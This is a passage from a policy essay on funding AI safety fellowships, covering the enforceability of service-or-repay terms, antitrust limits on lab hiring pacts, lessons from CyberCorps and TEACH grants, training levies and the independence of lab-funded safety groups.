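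English law matters because MATS also runs in London and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. It gives funders more freedom than California law does. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, breaking that promise meant losing later payments worth tens of millions of dollars. He broke it, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the term, ruling that a payment for breach is an unlawful penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In a case decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the company that collected it had lost nothing.

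A charity could use this argument. It may have a legitimate interest in getting researchers to work outside the labs even though it can't put a price on losing one.

The contract would also have to comply with the English rule against restraint of trade. Courts enforce a restriction on someone's work only if it is reasonable, and they look at its practical effect. In *Wyatt v Kreglinger and Fernau* (1933), a retired wool worker was to receive a pension as long as he stayed out of the wool trade, and the Court of Appeal held the agreement unenforceable. Employers usually defend such restrictions as protecting trade secrets or customer relationships. A charity risks losing neither when a fellow joins a lab, and no English court appears to have decided whether protecting its mission would justify a restriction.

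### Three terms a funder might use

The table applies these rules to a fellow who received a $92,000 stipend for a year-long extension and then took a $350,000 job at a lab. No court appears to have ruled on any of these terms in a charitable fellowship, so the last two columns are predictions.

| Term | Amount | California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the stipend | $92,000 | Fair chance, if the stipend isn't wages | Good chance |
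| Pay triple the stipend | $276,000 | Poor chance | Uncertain |
| Donate half of pay | $175,000 a year | Poor chance | Uncertain |

A repayment term is easiest to defend if the amount is no more than the charity spent, falls with each month of service, and is clear before the fellow signs. It is also easier to defend as cost recovery if everyone who doesn't serve has to repay, whatever they do instead. That would suit a funder who wants a year of nonprofit work for its money, but a funder who objects only to the labs would also be charging people who joined a bank or left research. Charging only those who joined a lab would fit that funder's aim better but would raise the question that the Los Angeles judges left open.

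A repayment set at a multiple of the stipend has to satisfy California's rule against contractual penalties. A payment fixed in the contract for a breach must have been reasonable when the parties signed, given the losses they could expect, and the fellow would have to show that it wasn't. A charity could argue that losing one researcher costs it more than one stipend, because it has to train more than one person, on average, for each one who serves. At $135,000 for each full-year fellow, with three quarters of them serving, the cost per fellow who serves would be $180,000, which is nearly double the stipend but far short of triple.

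The charity might instead call the payment a buyout, so that the fellow can choose to serve or to pay and breaks no promise by paying. Courts look at whether the choice is real. The charity's reasoning would count against it here, because it would have picked $276,000 on the grounds that a lower figure wouldn't keep fellows out of the labs. In 1916 the California Supreme Court rejected a price meant to stop people from taking certain jobs, so a buyout large enough to deter fellows would be harder to defend than a smaller one.

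The Future of Life Institute's donation clause has the same weakness, because it puts a price on joining certain companies instead of recovering a cost. The institute could reply that it isn't an employer and doesn't compete with the labs, but section 16600 isn't limited to employers' noncompetes. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed reasonable restraints in contracts between businesses. The institute might ask for similar treatment, but a fellow is a person looking for work. The law firm AALRR describes a case in which the Ninth Circuit threw out a doctor's entire settlement because one paragraph limited where the doctor could work in future.

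The clause would also be awkward to enforce because the donations go to someone else. If a fellow refused to donate, the institute would have lost no money, so ordinary damages might be close to nothing. It would have to ask the court to order the donations. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), the House of Lords ordered a man to resume paying an annuity to his late uncle's widow, as he had promised the uncle. But that contract named the widow, and a judge would find it harder to order payments to a charity that the fellow and the institute had yet to choose.

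The new California ban probably does not affect current Buterin fellows, because they accepted their awards before 2027 and starting a job triggers the donations.

### When the lab pays

A lab can pay off any fixed debt that a fellow owes. Leaving a buyout clause out of the contract doesn't prevent this, because a court would award only money anyway. A signing bonus is taxable income, and so, generally, is a debt that an employer pays for an employee, so the lab would have to spend more than the debt itself. If tax took 45%, it would have to spend about $167,000 to cover the $92,000 stipend and about $500,000 to cover triple that amount. A lab would probably pay the smaller sum for anyone it wanted to hire. The larger sum might make it hesitate over a junior researcher, but not over an exceptional one.

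The lab may then want protection of its own. California's new law still allows an employer to reclaim part of a signing bonus if the employee leaves within two years, as long as the amount owed falls over time and carries no interest. The employee must also have the option of receiving the bonus at the end of that period, with nothing to repay. But a fellow who needs the money to pay a charity can't wait two years for it, and so could end up replacing a one-year obligation to the charity with a two-year obligation to the lab.

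The charity might be able to sue the lab instead. Since *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a theatre manager lured away a rival's opera singer, English courts have allowed claims against employers who knowingly persuade people to break contracts. California allows a similar claim, but it wouldn't help if section 16600 made the fellow's promise void. A fellow who pays a buyout permitted by the contract hasn't broken it, so the charity would have no breach to sue over. A lab might also have a reason to pay for the fellow's defence, since a ruling against one funder's terms would make it easier to hire fellows from all funders.

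### Fellows who move and charities that won't sue

Fellowships recruit internationally, and many fellows leave the country where they trained. If someone who trained in Berkeley took a job in London, a charity with a Californian judgment would need to start a new claim in England to collect. A contract can name the court and the law that will govern disputes, but California courts may disregard that choice when a person works there. The charity might persist for $92,000, but probably not for the cost of the twelve-week programme.

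At the trucking company's collection rate of about 30%, a $92,000 debt would bring in about $28,000 on average, and one contested case could cost several times that. Lab employees are easier to find than former truck drivers and have more money, so a charity should collect a larger share, but the employees can also afford better lawyers.

A programme that took a young safety researcher to court would also have to explain itself to applicants, mentors and donors in a small field where people know each other. If it never sued, fellows would soon learn that it didn't enforce its terms in court. The charity could sue one person who had plainly ignored the terms and release everyone with a good excuse, but the first case would still test unsettled law.

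The trucking contracts reduced quitting even though the company collected so little, but this is weak reassurance for a charity, which would be relying on fellows not to ask a lawyer. A lab's recruiters would soon tell them to ask one. California also makes it unlawful for employers to put a void noncompete in an employment contract, so a court that treated fellows as employees could penalise the charity just for including the term.

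A funder can avoid most of these problems by paying after the service, as loan repayment schemes do. The stay-or-pay bans would then have little to apply to. The funder should still pay as soon as the year of service ends, because holding the money back in case the fellow later joined a lab would resemble the pension cancellation that the California Supreme Court refused to allow in 1965.

### Why labs can't agree not to hire fellows

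An agreement among the labs not to hire fellows for a year would remove the need to sue fellows, but the labs compete for researchers, and agreements between competitors not to hire certain workers usually break US antitrust law. Such agreements deprive workers of offers that would have raised their pay. Courts generally treat a bare no-hire agreement as illegal without asking whether it did harm, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

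In 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled, and four of them later paid $415 million to end a class action by workers. In 2025 the European Commission also fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to hire each other's staff.

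Labs might defend their agreement as a public safety measure. The National Society of Professional Engineers made that defence to the US Supreme Court in 1978. It had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that wanted an exception would have to ask Congress, as hospitals did after young doctors sued over the national system that matches them to training posts. In 2004 Congress protected that system from antitrust claims.

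MATS could seek the same result through separate contracts, with each lab promising not to hire fellows for a year in return for a place among the mentors. Courts are more lenient toward restrictions that support a genuine joint project. But if each lab signed only because its rivals were signing too, a court could treat the contracts as a single agreement among competitors, arranged through MATS.

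Californian law is another obstacle. Since 2024, section 16600 has expressly covered contracts to which the restrained person isn't a party, and courts were applying it to deals between companies before then. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) cites a 2012 ruling that voided one company's promise not to recruit another's employees. In *VL Systems, Inc. v. Unisen, Inc* (2007), a consulting firm's client had agreed to pay a set sum if it hired any of the firm's staff within a year. The client hired someone who had never worked on its project, and the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause but left open whether a narrower one would be valid. A placement fee faces a similar risk, so charging a lab only for fellows it had met through the programme would be safer.

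Charities that agree on common terms may also face antitrust claims. In the early 1990s the Justice Department challenged an agreement among leading American universities to offer the same financial aid to students admitted by more than one of them. An appeals court held that antitrust law applied to the universities even though they were nonprofits, but said that a judge had to weigh the agreement's benefits to poorer students before condemning it. Applicants could bring a similar complaint if every AI safety fellowship agreed to adopt the same service obligation, so it is safer for each charity to choose its own terms.

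## Whether there are enough qualifying jobs

A fellow who signs a service obligation promises to work for employers who haven't agreed to hire them. METR can't promise a job to someone it hasn't interviewed, and the charity that wrote the contract may have no jobs of its own. If employers stop hiring, a fellow who wants to serve can end up with the same debt as one who refuses. Hundreds of American students on the CyberCorps scholarship were in this position in 2025.

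### CyberCorps and the hiring freeze

CyberCorps has supported between 4,000 and 5,000 people since 2000. The National Science Foundation funds the scholarships through universities, and the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's HR agency, approves the jobs. Students get tuition and a stipend for up to three years. Oregon State University's *SFS Applicants* page warns that anyone who doesn't serve could owe more than $200,000.

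Graduates have 18 months to start a qualifying job. Jobs with state and local governments, Congress and some nonprofits qualify, as does teaching cybersecurity at a participating university. But the law requires the programme to place at least 70% of scholars in federal executive agencies, according to NSF (2023), so most of the jobs have to come from one employer.

Under the programme's contract, *Agreement to Serve or Repay* (2023), scholars who have served less than a year owe the whole award, and after that the debt falls with each year completed. Someone laid off after 11 months who couldn't find another qualifying job would still owe all of it.

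For most of the programme's history, few people worried about finding a post. When NSF wrote the current repayment rules, it considered giving scholars more time to finish their service but decided against it, partly because some might use the extra time to put off starting. NSF was thinking about reluctant graduates rather than employers who had stopped hiring. The only public commenter asked it to define when service would be "impossible" or cause "extreme hardship", two of the grounds for a waiver. NSF thought its examples were clear enough, but they didn't include a hiring freeze.

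In 2025 the Trump administration froze hiring and began to shrink the federal workforce. From February, NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Contract Management Agency withdrew offers to CyberCorps scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. The programme cancelled the Washington career fair where students usually meet agencies. In July its administrators advised scholars to "get creative" and reminded them that jobs with government contractors didn't count towards their service obligation.

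CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reported that some agencies at a September job fair had no vacancies, and that state and local jobs were scarce too. More than 200 scholars organised to seek relief. The freeze was pushing some people trained for public service to consider private-sector jobs that would pay enough to clear the debt. One student, who expected to owe $150,000, told Route Fifty, "I don't want to ever work for the government again".

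In November 2025 OPM promised a "mass deferment" of the deadlines once that autumn's government shutdown ended. It did not say how long the deferment would last, but said that it had not yet sent any scholars to repayment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue 'mass deferment' of deadlines for CyberCorps students*. An organiser of the student group said that deferments would do little because the main obstacle was the lack of hiring, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*.

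Events over the next few months supported the organiser's view. In December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks, offered 100 summer internships to scholars. Its parent department then went without funding from February to April 2026, and CISA cancelled the internships, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Scholars must complete an internship, which is often their route to a permanent job. CISA still hired some graduates for critical posts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026).

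The job placement situation in late 2026 is better but unclear. An OPM official said in April that the agency expected to place nearly all eligible scholars within a couple of months, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students*. OPM doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether it did. An undated OPM list of hiring pools shows 549 for CyberCorps, apparently the number of candidates available.

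On 30 July OPM told agencies to reserve posts for technology specialists and encouraged them to recruit through the scholarship and Tech Force, a newer scheme for two-year government jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that Tech Force had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November. The government is therefore hiring again, but scholars may have to compete with people who have no service obligation.

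Neither OPM nor NSF appears to have announced that the mass deferment took effect. Scholars who graduated in May 2025 reached their 18-month limit in November 2026. Those who still had no qualifying job could now owe the full amount unless they received an extension or a waiver.

### CyberAICorps keeps the same terms

NSF has since renamed the programme CyberAICorps and extended it to the security of AI systems and the use of AI in cybersecurity. NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities, in July 2026. Graduates can now work on a government body's AI or cybersecurity mission, so more jobs should qualify.

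NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* still requires service for at least the length of the scholarship and applies the 2023 repayment rules. According to NSF's *FAQ*, scholars are responsible for finding their own jobs, although the programme runs job fairs and agencies can hire scholars without the usual competition.

Students had suggested to CyberScoop that the government waive repayment for anyone who couldn't find a post, or award a scholarship only when a job was waiting. NSF's new terms include neither remedy.

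### Teachers who lost grants over paperwork

Even people who find a qualifying job can lose their award if the funder mishandles the paperwork. The US Department of Education's TEACH Grants give trainee teachers up to $4,000 a year. In return, they must teach a shortage subject at a school serving low-income families for four of the eight years after they finish their course. If they don't, the grants become loans, with interest charged from the day the money was paid.

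The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the grants of about 36,000 of more than 112,000 recipients had become loans by June 2014, and that more than 2,000 of these conversions were mistakes. In a 2018 study for the department, the American Institutes for Research found that grants had become loans for 63% of recipients who began their service period before July 2014.

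About a third of recipients whose grants had been converted to loans told the researchers that they had met the teaching requirement or were likely to. Until 2021, teachers had to certify their plans or their work every year, and a late or incomplete form could permanently turn the grant into a loan. The survey relied on people's own accounts, so a third is only a rough estimate of how many lost their grants through paperwork. Other recipients had left teaching or taken jobs that didn't qualify.

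After press coverage of the problem, the department agreed in December 2018 to reconsider these cases, and thousands of teachers got their grants back. Since July 2021, the department has no longer converted a grant into a loan because a teacher missed an annual form. It converts a grant only if the teacher asks, or if too little of the eight years remains to complete four years of teaching.

CyberCorps still treats missing paperwork as a reason to demand repayment. Scholars can get the demand reversed by proving that they did the work, but only before the debt goes to the Treasury for collection.

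### How many fellows other employers could take

No single employer in AI safety could freeze most of the qualifying jobs at once. But the organisations outside the labs are small, and funding isn't the only limit on their hiring. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers. Even well-funded teams could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision fell, so they preferred experienced people who could work with little help. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts.

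The interviews covered labs as well as nonprofits and government bodies, and MATS presents the results as impressions rather than statistics. MATS also has an interest in finding that employers value fellowships. No one appears to have published a count of junior vacancies outside the labs, but a rough calculation shows what an obligation would require.

Suppose N fellows sign each year, a share q of them would otherwise be at a lab, and each owes T years. If all of them serve and each senior researcher can supervise k juniors, the number of extra supervisors needed is

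S = NqT / k

About 270 MATS fellows a year could take the extension. If 30% would otherwise join a lab and each owes one year, employers outside the labs would need 81 extra posts at any one time. If each supervisor takes three juniors, they would also need 27 more supervisors. A two-year obligation would double both numbers. These are upper estimates, because some fellows would pay to leave the obligation.

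At $200,000 each, the 81 salaries would cost about $16 million a year, more than half of what three MATS cohorts cost with extensions. A large donor could pay that, but finding 27 experienced supervisors would be harder because labs want to hire them too, and an obligation on new fellows would not keep senior staff at nonprofits.

If employers can't add posts, the obligation mostly changes who fills the existing ones. Redwood Research might hire a fellow who owed a year of service instead of an equally good candidate who didn't, and the other candidate might then go to Anthropic. The charity behind the fellowship could report that its fellow had served, even though the number of researchers outside the labs hadn't changed.

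The shortage might ease if fellows who served stayed long enough to become supervisors. Fellows on the extension should be easier to place than other newcomers. Employers told MATS Research that three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently, and that they relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. A fellow with six to twelve months of further work and a well-known mentor could offer better evidence.

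Universities could take some of the rest. They have many experienced supervisors, though few specialise in AI safety. A postdoc usually needs a grant, and many PhD programmes admit students only once a year, so a fellow who finished soon after an intake might wait most of a year to start.

Government institutes have their own hiring limits and often require security checks or a particular nationality. CyberCorps avoids part of this problem by accepting only US citizens and permanent residents. AI safety fellowships recruit internationally, so a fellow could have the skills for a job at a government institute but be ineligible for it.

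The jobs may also change before fellows can take them. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. A fellow on a one-year extension faces some of that risk, but it would be especially unfair to hold a PhD student to a list of jobs drawn up five years earlier.

### Terms that would protect fellows

Before each cohort, a charity could ask nonprofits, universities and government institutes how many fellows they expect to hire, offer to pay part of the salaries, and require service from no more fellows than there are likely to be jobs. This is close to the guarantee that CyberCorps students wanted. Employers would still need to be able to reject individual fellows, so the contract would have to cover fellows who weren't hired.

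The table compares the two government schemes with terms a fellowship could use for a one-year obligation. The TEACH column gives the rules before the 2021 repair.

| Situation | CyberCorps | TEACH Grants before 2021 | Possible fellowship terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs more time | Deferral on request, with NSF's approval | Suspension for a few listed reasons | Automatic deferral for illness, parental leave or visa delays |
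| No qualifying job is available | Waiver at NSF's discretion | No release | Release after a six-month search |
| The person leaves partway through | Full debt if less than a year served | Full debt | Debt falls every month |
| A form is late | Repayment may be due | Grant could become a loan permanently | A reminder, and proof accepted at any time |

Deferring the obligation would do little by itself for a fellow who can't find a qualifying job, because it prolongs the period in which they have to avoid the labs. A fellow who owed one year of service and spent two years looking for a job would lose more from the wait than from the service. The contract should therefore set a date on which the obligation ends if the fellow has searched seriously.

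A fellow who wanted to join OpenAI could try to get released from the obligation by applying for nonprofit jobs and interviewing badly. The charity could require a reasonable number of applications and refuse to release anyone who had turned down a suitable offer. It should set a minimum salary for a suitable offer, since an employer who knows that a fellow needs a qualifying job has less reason to pay well. Some people would still evade the rules, but they would lose about $175,000 in lab pay during a six-month search if they didn't work in the meantime. If no other employer wants a fellow, the field also loses little by releasing them, unless the funder thinks that lab work itself does harm.

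With a broad list of qualifying jobs, fewer fellows would need to be released from their service obligation. The list could include safety research or policy work at any nonprofit, university or public body, as well as independent research and founding a new organisation. Fellows should be able to combine part-time jobs and change employers without restarting their service period. If the charity has to approve a job, it could promise an answer within two weeks and treat a missed deadline as approval, because employers won't hold a post open for long.

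The broadest rule would count every job outside the frontier labs, much as the Future of Life Institute's donation clause does. Fellows could then almost always find a qualifying job, but the charity might pay to train a safety researcher who spent the year working at a bank.

An employer could certify a fellow's work with one email a year. For independent researchers, a funder or mentor could confirm the work. With a few hundred fellows to track, the charity could telephone anyone who didn't reply before it considered asking for money.

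## Whether employer money adds training and keeps it independent

Labs could pay for more fellowships and more of the jobs outside labs that a service obligation requires. How much this would add depends on how much existing funding it replaces. If a lab covers a levy by closing its own fellowship, or a charity stops funding MATS because a levy now funds it, the number of researchers may hardly change. An organisation that relies on lab money may also become more reluctant to criticise labs.

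### How a training levy works

Most training levies return money to the employers who pay them. In a levy-grant scheme, each firm in an industry pays a share of its payroll into a fund, and the fund gives it a grant for each person it trains to an approved standard. The firm's net bill is

N = rP − gn

where r is the levy rate, P the payroll, g the grant per trainee and n the number of trainees. With a 1% rate, a £10 million payroll and a £10,000 grant, a firm that trains nobody loses £100,000. A firm that trains ten people breaks even, and one that trains 15 gains £50,000. The firm owes the levy whatever it does, so only the grant gives it a reason to take on another trainee. If it would have trained that person anyway, the grant changes nothing.

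Britain adopted this system on a large scale in 1964, when the Industrial Training Act let ministers create a training board for each industry. Small firms complained about the paperwork and about paying for training that mostly helped larger ones. In 1973 Parliament let firms avoid the levy if they trained enough people for their own needs, which removed much of the pressure to train for the industry as a whole. The government abolished most of the boards in the early 1980s. Manufacturers had fewer apprentices by then than in 1964, but manufacturing was also shrinking, so the fall is weak evidence of how well the boards worked.

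The Construction Industry Training Board still charges builders 0.35% of their payroll and 1.25% of what they pay many of their subcontractors, and gives grants for training. Like AI labs, construction firms often lose the people they train to competitors, so the case for sharing the cost of training is similar. However, the board regularly has to show that most of the industry supports its levy, including the firms that pay most of it. If an AI levy needed similar consent, two or three large labs could block it.

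### The Apprenticeship Levy

Since April 2017, UK employers have paid 0.5% of any part of their annual pay bill above £3 million. In England the money went into an online account with a 10% top-up from the government, and employers had 24 months to spend it on apprenticeships. An employer with a £10 million pay bill paid £35,000 a year and had £38,500 to spend.

The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from 495,000 in 2016–17 to 376,000 the next year and 349,000 by 2021–22, according to Tahir (2023), in *Investment in training and skills*, a chapter from the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The government had wanted three million starts between 2015 and 2020 and got about two million. But it had tightened the rules on what counted as an apprenticeship, and Tahir thinks this affected numbers more than the new subsidies did.

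*The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021) compared employers who paid the levy with similar employers who didn't, before and after 2017, to separate its effect from that of the other reforms. Low-level apprenticeships fell less among the payers, and high-level ones rose more. Among payers just above the threshold, the number of apprentices starting each year rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per 100 employees relative to non-payers. That is a large effect because these firms had previously started about one apprentice per 100 employees at each of the two lower levels and 0.1 at the higher level. Other kinds of training didn't fall.

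The comparison probably overstates the levy's effect. Non-payers relied on a separate government budget, and Patrignani and colleagues note that some may have trained fewer apprentices than they wanted because that money ran short. Part of the gap could therefore come from non-payers training less rather than payers training more.

The mix of apprentices also changed during the levy years. Higher-level courses, some at degree level or above, grew from 4% of starts before the levy to 19% in 2018–19 and almost 30% in 2021–22. Between 2016–17 and 2021–22, starts fell by 37% among people under 19 and by 27% among those aged 19 or over. EDSK's *Runaway training* found that 46% of apprentices had worked for their employer for at least six months before starting their apprenticeship.

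Some of this was relabelling, or renaming existing training to qualify for a subsidy. The Edge Foundation's *Edge publishes report to examine the impact of apprenticeship reforms* describes levy payers converting courses they already ran into apprenticeships. EDSK's figure is weaker evidence of relabelling, because an existing employee may still learn something new. The National Audit Office found that half of the employers whose staff trained under an earlier English scheme, Train to Gain, would have arranged similar training without the subsidy. Tahir writes that when the government closed that scheme and moved its trainees onto apprenticeships, some employees didn't know they had become apprentices.

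The government has replaced the Apprenticeship Levy with the Growth and Skills Levy, which still applies to pay bills above £3 million, according to HR Grapevine's *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026). The government's factsheet, *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), sets out the main changes. Since August, employers have no longer received the 10% top-up, and new money in their accounts expires after 12 months. Once an account is empty, the employer pays 25% of the cost of training new apprentices aged 25 or over, up from 5%. The government has also stopped funding 16 kinds of apprenticeship, including those for team leaders and chartered managers, because employers were using some courses mainly for established staff.

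Employers can now spend levy money on short courses too. Three of the first ten courses are for managers who want to adopt AI. Before the change, Tahir warned that funding training other than apprenticeships could mean paying for a lot of training that employers already did.

### Quebec's choice between training and paying

In 1995 Quebec required employers to spend at least 1% of payroll on training or pay the difference to the government. In 2004 it exempted firms with payrolls between C$250,000 and C$1 million. *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?* (Dostie, 2012) examines what happened when the duty ended. It compares medium-sized workplaces with smaller and larger ones whose obligations hadn't changed, and then with workplaces in neighbouring Ontario, which had no such law.

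After the exemption, the share of employees in classroom training at medium-sized workplaces fell by about seven percentage points relative to the comparison groups, while the share learning informally from a colleague or supervisor rose by about 11 points. Dostie concludes that the law had pushed firms towards formal courses, which they could document, and away from informal training, which didn't count, without increasing training. The estimates are imprecise, and they measure how many people were trained, not for how long, so a firm that replaced a week's course with an afternoon beside a colleague would appear to train as much as before.

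CIRANO's more recent *Quebec’s 1% Act at 30* is more favourable to the law. It reports that the law made employers substantially more likely to offer training, but that poor data make its overall effectiveness hard to judge. The requirement may have little effect on large firms. The Canadian HR Reporter's *Approaching its 15th anniversary, ‘one-per-cent training law’ seen as one more tax* says that they already met it, and that some multinationals spent 8% to 10% of payroll on training.

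### A levy on a handful of rich labs

Frontier labs resemble those multinationals. If a lab with a $3 billion payroll paid a 0.5% levy into an account that it could spend on safety fellowships, it would have $15 million a year for them. Anthropic's fellowship would have cost roughly $14 million a year since early 2025 if its current terms had applied throughout. A levy designed like Britain's could therefore refund almost everything such a lab already spent on fellowships and produce hardly any new fellows.

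A lab could also easily relabel its induction course for engineers as "safety training". An auditor would struggle to object, because researchers can't agree where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. But an AI levy might cover only five or ten companies, compared with almost 17,000 accounts under Britain's levy, so an inspector could visit each of them.

The simplest remedy is to spend the money only on programmes that labs don't run. There would then be nothing for labs to relabel, but they would also have no new incentive to train people themselves, and some might cut their own fellowships to cover the bill. The change in the number of fellows would be

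ΔF = (L − C) / c − R / k

Here L is the levy money that reaches outside programmes, C is the amount by which charities reduce their own funding, and R is the amount labs cut from their fellowships. An outside fellow costs c and a lab fellow costs k. The table uses a $28 million levy, enough for three MATS cohorts a year with extensions, and sets c at $78,000 and k at $125,000.

| Charities cut | Labs cut | Change in fellows per year |
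|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | About 360 more |
| $14 million | $5 million | About 140 more |
| $28 million | $5 million | 40 fewer |

The first row also assumes that MATS or other programmes could find mentors for 360 more people, which they probably couldn't do quickly.

In the last row, the levy adds no training, so it would count as a failure in an evaluation like Dostie's. But the charities would have $28 million to spend on something else, such as salaries at nonprofits, which would satisfy anyone whose main complaint is that charities subsidise the labs. A levy can therefore be fair without adding any training, and its supporters should say which result they want.

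Employers can also pass a payroll levy on to their workers. They rarely cut pay, but they can give smaller rises for a few years. Tahir says the Apprenticeship Levy already works much like an extra contribution to National Insurance, the British payroll tax, and economists generally expect workers to bear a good part of such taxes in the long run. An AI levy of 0.23% of payroll, the rate that would cover MATS, would cost a researcher on $350,000 only about $800 a year at most. Labs that compete hard for the same people might pass on less.

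### Why METR refuses money from lab staff

A lab that pays for a training programme gains some influence over it, but the risk to independence is greater for organisations that judge the labs. METR tests advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them, and OpenAI brought it in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. If METR depended on OpenAI's money, outsiders would have reason to doubt its conclusions even if they were correct.

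METR takes no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". But in an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as these made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers.

Under the stricter rule, METR can't take donations from Anthropic's staff, who have pledged about $20 billion in shares to charity. In the same appeal, METR said that it competes with labs for researchers and that the pay at AI companies made recruiting harder. When METR can't afford a salary, fellows also have one fewer qualifying job.

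The rule also does not make METR fully independent. Labs give it the model access and large amounts of free usage it needs for its research, so a lab that disliked a report could make the next one harder to write by cutting these back.

### How overseers could come to depend on lab wealth

A lab can influence the groups that watch it without threatening anyone. Critics of lab-linked philanthropy expect this to happen through many separate, sincere decisions. Employees who own shares in a lab give to safety groups whose work seems sensible to them. They will probably favour a group that designs tests for the lab's voluntary safety policy over one that wants the government to stop the lab's next model. The first group then grows while the second struggles, and young researchers notice which topics lead to jobs. Even if nobody ever asks these organisations to withhold findings, after some years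 few could publish one that seriously hurt the lab without risking their funding.

One could reply that donors always support work they believe in. Employees disagree with one another, and some might pay for sharp criticism of their own company. Governments and foundations with no link to the labs also fund safety work. METR's supporters, for example, include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute.

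The most important question is whether employees would hold the same views if they owned no shares, but nobody can observe that directly. A rough test would be to track the budgets of groups that call for binding limits on AI and of groups that help labs with voluntary measures. If lab-linked money came to dominate and the groups calling for binding limits fell behind, the critics would look more convincing, though those groups might also fall behind because their work was worse.

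The ARM Fund makes a related argument for paying researchers outside the labs, who may find it easier to say that a lab is acting irresponsibly. It also expects labs to prefer safety measures that help their finances. The fund raises money for such researchers, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the incentives it describes are real.

A training programme is less exposed to pressure from funders than METR because it doesn't publish assessments of labs, but it does choose mentors and topics. If OpenAI paid a third of MATS's budget, MATS staff might hesitate to add a mentor who had campaigned to shut OpenAI down, even if nobody at OpenAI raised the subject. MATS already relies on labs for many of its mentors, so refusing their money would remove only part of the pressure.

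### What a pooled fund can fix

Supporters of lab money answer that labs could pay into a common fund and let independent people decide who gets it. No lab could then reward a friendly group or punish a critic directly.

Pooling also limits the damage if a lab leaves. If a lab provides 30% of the fund's income and the fund provides 40% of a nonprofit's budget, the nonprofit loses 12% of its budget when the lab leaves (0.3 × 0.4). If the lab had given that 40% directly, the nonprofit would lose the full 40%. Pooling protects a critic of the whole industry much less than a critic of one company, because labs share many interests and might leave together, perhaps after the fund's grantees helped to pass a strict law. If labs supplied 90% of the fund and all of them left, the nonprofit would lose 36% of its budget.

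The AI Safety Fund already pools companies' money, but their own industry body manages it. To be more independent, a fund would need a board that labs could not appoint or dismiss. Labs would also have to pay several years of funding in advance and give up any right to choose the recipients.

### Britain's gambling levy

Gambling companies in Britain used to fund research on gambling harm by choice, much as labs now fund safety research. Their licences required them to give something each year to organisations working on research, education or treatment, but they could decide how much. Some gave as little as £1 a year, according to the government's announcement of a compulsory levy, *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024).

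The old system already partly separated donors from funding decisions. *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts* (Forward, Bramley and colleagues) explains in its funding note that donations went to a charity, GambleAware, while the regulator decided what research to fund. Many critics still didn't trust the results. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, told Times Higher Education (*Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, 2025) that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of what was wrong with gamblers, but less so with research that blamed its own products and advertising. This is a campaigner's impression, not a measurement of bias, but it suggests that a pooled fund that relies on voluntary donations may struggle to win trust.

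*Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* had proposed a stricter arrangement: a 1% levy on the industry's earnings, with the research money going to a body with no ties to gambling, such as the Medical Research Council.

The levy that began in April 2025 is close to that proposal. It applies to gross gambling yield, which is roughly what operators keep after paying out winnings. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, lists rates of 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.2% for bingo halls. The rates reflect operating costs and how much harm each kind of gambling does. An AI levy could similarly charge higher rates to developers of the most capable models. Even the lowest gambling rate, 0.1%, would cover the $28 million for MATS if the labs' combined revenue were $28 billion.

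The government expected the gambling levy to raise £100 million a year. Murray (2025), a minister, told Parliament that it raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, and the industry has no say in how the money is spent. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, controls most of the research share, and the gambling regulator spends a small part of it.

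The research share came to £22.1 million for 2025–26. According to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, the money has paid for 19 research partnerships, 32 quick reviews of existing evidence and a centre led by four universities. The centre will train new gambling researchers, which makes this levy a closer model for AI safety than one that pays for apprenticeships.

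Even so, the first big funding call caused a row. It required applicants to find partners outside universities and listed industry as an option. UKRI revised the details seven times in under two months. It said that nobody had to work with gambling companies and that it would allow such work only when the research required it, and only for limited periods. Prochaska welcomed the clarification but thought that groups with gambling money could still take part.

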